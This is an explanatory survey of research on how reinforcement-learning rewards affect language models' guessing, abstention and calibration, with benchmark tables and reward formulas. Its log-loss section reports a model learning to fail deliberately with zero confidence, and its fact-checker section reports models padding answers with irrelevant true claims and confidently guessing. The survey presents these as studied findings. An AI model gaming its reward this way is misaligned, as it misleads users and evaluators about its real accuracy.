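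Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separated attempt inflation from real improvement. They counted the factual questions each model left without a usable answer, then measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) only on the questions that every model in the group had attempted, so that a model couldn't gain accuracy merely by attempting more.

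| Model | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.4% | 0.591 | 2,492 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (SFT) | 17.5% | 0.640 | 76 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | 17.1% | 0.600 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 81 |

In the Qwen models, the difference was almost entirely attempt inflation. The two reasoning versions answered over 2,400 more questions than the chat model but were no better on the questions that all three attempted. Tu and colleagues present this as part of a "tax" that comes with RLVR, though they note that reasoning-heavy SFT has similar effects. In their table, SFT alone was enough to produce the increase, since the model trained to imitate R1 left 76 questions unanswered and the one trained with reinforcement learning left 63. The 14-billion-parameter versions showed the same pattern,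 with 1,136 unanswered questions for the chat model, 102 after SFT and 103 for the reinforcement learning model.

A model can evidently learn a readiness to answer by imitating text in which every problem ends with an answer. R1 wrote the text in this case, so the readiness may still come from a reward used to train R1.

DeepSeek's own pair, R1 and V3, looks better. R1 answered 399 more questions than V3, but it was also 7 points more accurate on the questions both answered, and better calibrated. Its higher score on SimpleQA in Yao and colleagues' study therefore probably reflects better recall as well as more guessing. Tu and colleagues describe accuracy as modest on the questions that only the reasoning model attempted.

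### When reinforcement learning is the only change

To find out whether reinforcement learning itself reduces abstention, researchers need to test the same model before and after it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this with four small open models. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a binary reward, and tested it on unanswerable questions. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

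After the training, all four models abstained less often on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards, and the other three models declined 1% or less afterwards. Although the training contained only mathematics, the models also abstained less often on SelfAware, a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. After training, they declined between 1% and 16% of those.

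The fall fits the incentive that a binary reward creates, since every training problem had an answer. The models' tendency to answer also carried over to a subject that the rewarded training did not cover.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. To make these, they had a language model delete a necessary piece of information or make it vague. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the SelfAware questions. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after the ordinary training. The smallest model declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems until the share of unanswerable training problems rose to 30%.

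The 99% on SelfAware is less impressive than it looks because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question, including the capital of France, would have scored 100%. The training also still gave zero for abstaining on a problem that had an answer. It taught models to recognise a defective problem, which is different from recognising a sound question whose answer they never learned.

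*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention much more widely, with 20 data sets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or have answers that changed after the model's training. Others leave out essential information, as when a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone for a dog and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

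Other researchers most often quote the finding that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from two models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, which both learned to reason through SFT, so it is evidence about imitating reasoning text rather than reinforcement learning.

In the same paper, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how each stage of Tülu 3's training affected abstention, using copies of the model that its developers had published after each stage. SFT and then preference training generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing context, where SFT caused a sharp drop. RLVR, the last stage and the one that trains on outcomes, then reduced it. The 70-billion-parameter version gave consistent results. The RLVR stage covered mathematics and precise instruction-following, so here too the effect spread beyond the tasks that the reward checked.

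When the researchers allowed s1.1 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed level or fell. Results for o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubts about whether the question had an answer, but the model then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

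The problem seems to lie more in how the model behaves than in its ability to detect questions it shouldn't answer, and it is partly reversible. Kirichenko and colleagues got both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often, with few additional needless refusals, just by adding instructions that described when not to answer.

The two experiments are fairly strong evidence that a binary reward makes models less willing to abstain, but neither tests exactly the closed-book case. A model needs different information to recognise a question nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are, than to recognise one that somebody can, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. The closest controlled test is probably still the one by Kang and colleagues, in which a model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, and abstained when abstaining scored better.

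### What released models show

Attempt inflation was also visible in commercial models. In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card, a document on a model's safety tests, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It included results on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about public figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

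The newer and more capable o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1. The reported rates appear to be shares of all questions, in which case o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 about 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and said more research was needed to find the cause. Since o1 was also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, the comparison can't show the effect of adding it.

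OpenAI's later comparison on SimpleQA shows the opposite pattern. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained far more often than o4-mini. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right.

By late 2026, the differences between companies were even larger. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the October 2026 version of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. It reports a hallucination rate with the same definition as before, the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model didn't get right. For the leading models, Artificial Analysis reported these rates in October and November:

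| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on this test, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If it answers about 68% of the questions correctly, which was the best score before its release, then the first figure, a rate of 59%, means that about 19% of all its answers are wrong, not 59%.

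For some models, we can calculate the full split from published figures. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the net score N and the hallucination rate h are written as fractions, the share of right answers is (N + h) ÷ (1 + h). Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its share of right answers is (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ 1.11, or about 59%. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reports a net score of 46 and an accuracy of 68%, and we can calculate the other figures from these.

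| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon but also made over four times as many errors. Carbon is therefore much safer for someone who doesn't check the answers, though someone who checks them all may prefer Fable 5.1. Argon's 4% came with a larger loss of correct answers. Its net score was no better than 46, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

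A very low rate can also mean that a model hardly answers. On an earlier list from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't reason before answering.

Rates can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, a year before Argon's 4%. These earlier figures come from the original version of the test. Version 1.1 omits questions that had become too easy, so the rise from GPT-6 Astra's 51% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may not be a real deterioration. However, removing questions that nearly every model answers correctly should lower accuracy much more than it changes this rate.

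Such differences can't be reliably attributed to a training method, because the companies don't publish their recipes. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Any of the three could have lowered its hallucination rate. A larger model may have learned more facts in pretraining, a new reward may have made abstaining worthwhile, or the model may have learned to abstain by imitating examples of "I don't know". Instructions that a company adds to every conversation can also change how often a model abstains, without any training.

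OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use reinforcement learning on a large scale, yet their released models range from declining almost every question they can't answer to guessing on most of them. Extensive outcome training therefore neither makes guessing inevitable nor eliminates it. To say more, outsiders would need counts of right, wrong and declined answers from before and after each stage of training. The Tülu 3 checkpoints made such counts possible for a small open model, but no leading company has provided them for its own models.

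## Can the reward be changed so that admitting uncertainty pays?

Under a binary reward, guessing always beats "I don't know" because a wrong answer costs nothing. The obvious repair is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

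p − (1 − p) × L

If L = t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, the expected score is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if the model is more than t sure.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The reward that taught Kang and colleagues' model to abstain (+2 for right, −3 for wrong, 0 for abstaining) has a threshold of 60%.

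A developer can get the same effect without a penalty by giving t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so both versions produce the same advantages.

### The eight answers again

In the earlier example, a model answered a question eight times. It was right twice, wrong four times and abstained twice. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the mean score is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83.

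| Answer | Number | Score | Advantage with penalty | Advantage with binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1 | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.58 |

Abstaining now scores above average, so training makes it more likely. This happens whenever the share of attempts that are right is below the threshold t. Here, 2 of 6 attempts (33%) are right, and t is 50%. If four attempts had been right and two wrong, training would have discouraged abstaining. Nobody has to find out beforehand which questions the model can answer, because the model's own success rate on each question determines whether training encourages it to abstain.

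The penalty also lets the model learn from some groups that contain no right answer. If six answers are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, compared with 0 under the binary reward. But a group of eight wrong answers still produces no update, so a model that never says "I don't know" must first learn the phrase by imitation, as Goldberg suggested.

### Three scores instead of two

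Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, a different team from the one behind SimpleQA, tested this reward on two small open models. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Here are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
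| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| GRPO, +1 or −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| GRPO, +1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

With the three-valued reward, the model gave about one fewer right answer and about 33 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. With the two-valued reward, which scored abstaining as −1 like any other failure, the model stopped abstaining altogether.

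The third row is the fairest test of imitation. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label if none was right. The resulting model declined almost as often as the one trained with the three-valued reward, but it chose badly which questions to decline, and its attempts were no more accurate than before training. With the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, imitation raised accuracy on attempted questions from 27% to 46%, but the three-valued reward raised it to 59%. Gekhman and colleagues got good results from similar labels when the test questions closely resembled the training questions, so imitating such labels can work, but it seems more fragile than training with the reward.

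The difference was largest on school mathematics, which the training did not cover. The Llama model originally solved 83.0% of the problems. After imitation training with "I don't know" labels, it declined to answer 91.3% of them. After training with the three-valued reward, it declined to answer 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

One reason may be that fixed labels go out of date as the model changes. Wei and colleagues also tried adding such labels to the three-valued reward, giving +1 for "I don't know" on questions the original model had never answered correctly. The average score fell slightly, which they attribute to the labels no longer matching what the model knew.

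They also varied the score for abstaining, this time with retrieved documents in the prompt. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores a, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above a threshold of (1 + a)/2.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
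| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model declined more questions as the threshold rose, as the theory predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which also scores an abstention as 0. If the measure gave half a point for abstaining, the model in the last row would score highest. The right score for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

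### Telling the model what an error costs

That harm varies by question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They propose *open-rubric* questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. For example, the rule might give abstaining 75% of the credit for a right answer. A model can then guess when a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining, and abstain when it scores much worse.

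They tested the idea in February 2026 with four leading models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also gave each model a simple safeguard. The model answered a question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed, and if they didn't, "I don't know" replaced the answer. Without a stated rule, the safeguard had these effects:

| Model | Right → right with safeguard | Wrong → wrong with safeguard |
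|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's errors by two thirds, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at each of the four penalties in the first table of this section. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the improvement came from having the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

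Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The same paper also reports results for a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Without a stated rule, it got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When told that errors carried no penalty, it declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right. So it answered about 62 more questions per hundred and got about six more right. It had been declining questions on which it had roughly a one in ten chance of being right, and it could stop doing so when instructed.

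This experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how well a model would follow stated stakes if its reward depended on them. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

### Paying for an honest number

If a model reported an accurate probability with each answer, users could apply their own thresholds without telling the model. Damani and colleagues designed a reward for this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, discusses what might be wrong with its answer and states a confidence q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

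c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the answer's chance of being right, p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, and −0.40 if it states 100%.

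The reward is closely related to the thresholds above. Imagine that someone picks a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 after the model has stated q. If q is above t, the answer counts and scores c. Otherwise the model gets t points for abstaining. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is

qc + (1 − q²)/2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2qc − q², which is the RLCR reward with the square multiplied out (c² = c because c is 0 or 1). RLCR therefore rewards the model as if it faced every threshold at once, while a three-valued reward uses only one threshold.

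Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they then asked it to answer every question and state its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The model had learned to decide whether to answer, using a 50% confidence threshold, but not to estimate its confidence accurately.

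### Why log loss can reward deliberate failure

Log loss worked well for Xie and colleagues in supervised training, but it has a flaw as part of this reward. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

At p = 0.3 this is about −0.31. But a model can score exactly 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, because it has predicted its failure perfectly.

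| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, with confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log loss, an honest attempt scores higher on average than a deliberately wrong answer only if the chance of being right is above about 65%. With the Brier score, any chance above zero is enough. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if they are bounded and a right answer earns enough points. Log loss is unbounded, so no fixed number of points is enough for every chance of being right.

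A guessing game demonstrated the problem. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. After training with log loss, it answered −1 with confidence 0 nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. After training with the Brier score, it got 34.4% right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

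The flaw did less harm with real questions. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the log-loss version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, with no sign that it failed on purpose. But when a model was rewarded only for calibration, and not for right answers, it gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

### What RLCR achieved

The main experiment used the same small model and 20,000 training questions as Damani and colleagues' experiment with a binary reward. The researchers had removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer many of these questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

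| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on six other data sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward (RLVR) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved calibration on both the training task and unfamiliar ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifier in the third row, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first one's answers were right, achieved most of the same improvement. A developer can therefore correct much of the poor calibration caused by a binary reward without changing the reward. But RLCR was clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks.

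The gain came mostly from the reward rather than from the discussion of doubts. Telling the RLCR model to skip that discussion raised its ECE on the unfamiliar data from 0.21 to 0.26, while asking the RLVR model to include one lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

The average of 0.21 hides large differences between data sets:

| Data set | Accuracy of RLCR model | ECE before training | ECE after RLVR | ECE after RLCR |
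|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The model must have become underconfident on CommonsenseQA, because it was wrong too rarely for overconfidence to explain a gap of 0.30 between its confidence and its accuracy. It was still overconfident on SimpleQA. If nearly all of each gap runs in one direction, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, and about 46% on SimpleQA, where it got 12% right. Part of what carried over to new subjects was therefore a general shift towards middling confidence, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones.

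In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They gave one version an SFT warm-up on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 had written the discussion of doubts. This version had the best calibration on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 0.18 against 0.25 for RLCR alone, but its accuracy there was only 43.8%, against 50.9%. Most of this loss came from a formatting habit learned in the mathematics training, rather than from forgetting, as the researchers first suspected. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. An extra instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%.

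### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In 2026, Ma and colleagues argued that accuracy and calibration conflict when a single reward combines them. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and found that its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Training for accuracy makes successful lines of reasoning more likely, and those tend to be the confident ones, so average confidence rises. If the model is overconfident, better calibration requires average confidence to fall. Ma and colleagues prove that under these conditions the two goals push the model's parameters in opposing directions.

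This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which shows that the best possible model is both accurate and honest but doesn't cover how easily training produces such a model. A combined reward can also mislead training. Suppose a model answers a question correctly eight times, stating 90% confidence seven times and 30% once. The RLCR reward is 0.99 for each of the first seven answers and 0.51 for the last. The last answer scores below average, so GRPO makes all of it less likely, including its correct reasoning.

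Ma and colleagues' repair, called DCPO, separates the two parts. The reward for a right answer affects only the reasoning and the answer, and a second reward affects only the stated confidence. The target for the confidence lies between the result of that answer (1 or 0) and the success rate of its whole group. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
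|---|---|---|
| GRPO, asked to state confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's accuracy was 4.3 points below DCPO's but only 0.9 points below GRPO's when the GRPO model was given the same instruction to state its confidence. The gap with GRPO was larger on some tests. RLCR scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while GRPO scored 40.0%. On one programming benchmark, RLCR scored 26.7% and GRPO 32.0%.

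One weakness of DCPO is that it scores confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the target is the average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the group's accuracy (0.7), it is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average distance is then smallest when the model always states 85% confidence, even though its accuracy is 70%.

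### Models that only ever write high numbers

A second objection is that models may already be overconfident when this training starts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Their stated confidence was high even when their answers were wrong.

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. The paper proves that training pushes the model towards or away from a number in proportion to the probability that the model writes it. If a model almost never writes "0.3", it gets almost no feedback on whether 0.3 would have been a better estimate. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly shifted between a few values that it wrote often. After training, its accuracy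 was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy is CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then selected examples so that every target value appeared equally often. For a question with a 70% success rate, the targets are again 0.85 and 0.35, but weighted by how often the model is right or wrong, they average to 0.70, and the fine-tuning loss preserves that average.

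All training used mathematics, but most of the eight other test sets consisted of factual questions:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | Accuracy, other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
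| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.71 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.73 |

CalibSFT alone lowered the confidence scores to a more realistic level but made them slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the other tests. Adding reinforcement learning improved both, so here too imitation worked best as preparation for reinforcement learning.

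RLCR was slightly more accurate than RLVR in this comparison, and DCPO had no clear advantage over RLCR. Ma and colleagues used the same model and similar training data, so the drop in accuracy they found probably depends on details of the training. The transfer from mathematics to factual questions is encouraging, although an average gap of 17 or 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

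### A calibrated number next to a flat assertion

Damani and colleagues asked their models who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR model answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence. The RLCR model wrote that it would need to look this up, then answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek". It then wrote that Schiedek was not a well-known figure in the field and gave its confidence as 25%.

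The number is an improvement, but the model still supplied a wrong name, and RLCR gives it no reason to withhold a guess. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which is never below zero, so even an unlikely guess scores on average at least as well as declining with a confidence of 0. Kalai and colleagues point out more generally that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. If a product displays only the answer, or if readers ignore the number, the result is the same kind of confident error as before.

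A three-valued reward changes what the model asserts, because the model can say "I don't know" instead of giving a name. But it only lets the model choose between a plain answer and none, while people also use phrases in between, such as "I think it was" or "I would guess". Kalai and colleagues note that scoring schemes based on right, wrong and abstain don't yet cover such language. In the closest test among these experiments, the CalibSFT researchers had models rate their confidence as "low", "medium" or "high". Calibration training worked with these labels too, but they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than percentages did. The labels were still attached to an answer, and the reward didn't depend on how tentatively the model worded the answer itself.

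Developers could hide every answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold. How well this works depends on how reliably the model gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.73 on TriviaQA, which is good enough to be useful. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA, where almost nine in ten of its answers were wrong, its AUROC was 0.60, so hiding its least confident answers would work only slightly better than hiding answers at random.

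## Can a fact-checker serve as the reward?

Most of the rewards described so far compare a short answer with a reference. A biography has no single reference answer because there are many good ways to write it, and it may contain thirty claims, some true and some false. To use such answers in outcome training, developers usually grade them with an automatic fact-checker built from language models and a search engine. Because it consults outside evidence, the fact-checker should make fewer mistakes about unfamiliar claims than the learned reward model that misled training in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

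### How a long answer gets a score

FActScore (2023) uses a language model to split a text into short claims, retrieves Wikipedia passages about each, and has a model judge whether the passages support it. The score is the share of supported claims. This works for biographies, but other texts also contain opinions and comparisons that nobody can verify, such as a remark that a plant pigment is like a superhero cape. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims. It searches Google for each claim and gives a language model up to ten results to judge it by.

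If an answer contains T claims, of which S are supported, then:

- precision P = S ÷ T
- recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- VeriScore = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. Suppose K is 20. A biography with 25 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and a VeriScore of 0.67. A reply with one supported claim and nothing else has a precision of 100% but a VeriScore of 0.10. A reward based on precision alone would favour the one-claim reply.

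VeriScore counts claims as unsupported even when search results leave them undecided, so a "hallucination rate" based on it includes claims that may well be true. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest undecided.

### Ranking a model's own answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used a fact-checker to choose training examples. In a pilot experiment, Llama 2 7B had a FActScore of 39.1% on biographies, or 55.4% with retrieval. The researchers used DPO to make the biographies written with retrieval more likely than those written without it. The model's score without retrieval fell to 23.5%, and the average number of errors per biography rose from 22 to 35, presumably because the more accurate examples contained facts it hadn't learned. When the researchers instead ranked the model's own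 biographies by FActScore and trained it on those pairs, its score rose from 39.1% to 41.6%.

The full method, FLAME, first fine-tunes a model on its own answers to factual prompts and on human answers to other prompts. It then applies DPO, with some pairs ranked by a fact-checker and others by helpfulness. With Llama 2 70B, the biography score was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after standard training, and a language model judged the answers about as helpful, with a win rate of 51.2%. Most of that 5.6-point gain came from training the model to imitate its own answers. FLAME was already 4.8 points ahead after supervised fine-tuning, at 49.5% to 44.7%, and DPO then lowered both scores.

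### Why relevance has to count

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as a reward during reinforcement learning. The original program took about two minutes to check an answer, and they cut this to under five seconds. Their reward is

S ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge finds the answer better than a reference model's, otherwise 0)

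The first term measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer useful and on topic. A response in the wrong format scores −1.

The third term was necessary because a model can score well on the other two by making true statements about something else. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

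They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of the trained model's answers that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| SFT on its most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on precision | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
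| SFT, then GRPO on precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO on precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The published headline result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision, comes from the last row. The answers in the fifth row were the most precise and detailed but had the lowest win rate, because many of their facts had little to do with the question.

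Even the version in the last row can reward padding. An answer with ten claims, five of them supported, scores 5/11, or 0.45, on the precision term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises this to 15/21, or 0.71. That gain of 0.26 outweighs the loss of the relevance bonus, which is worth at most 0.1.

### When declining pays

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, applied the fact-checker to the model's reasoning. Their reward for short questions has three parts. The model gets +1 or −1 for its format. It gets +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The third part is the share of factual claims in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports.

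On the answer score alone, a model with probability p of being right scores an average of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, if it answers, and 1 if it declines. Answering therefore scores higher only if p is above two thirds. A model that is 60% sure should decline, and so should a model facing a test as hard as SimpleQA, where it is almost always wrong.

The results mostly follow from this score. The model was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the test was 300 SimpleQA questions:

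| Reward | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format and reasoning | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and answer | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
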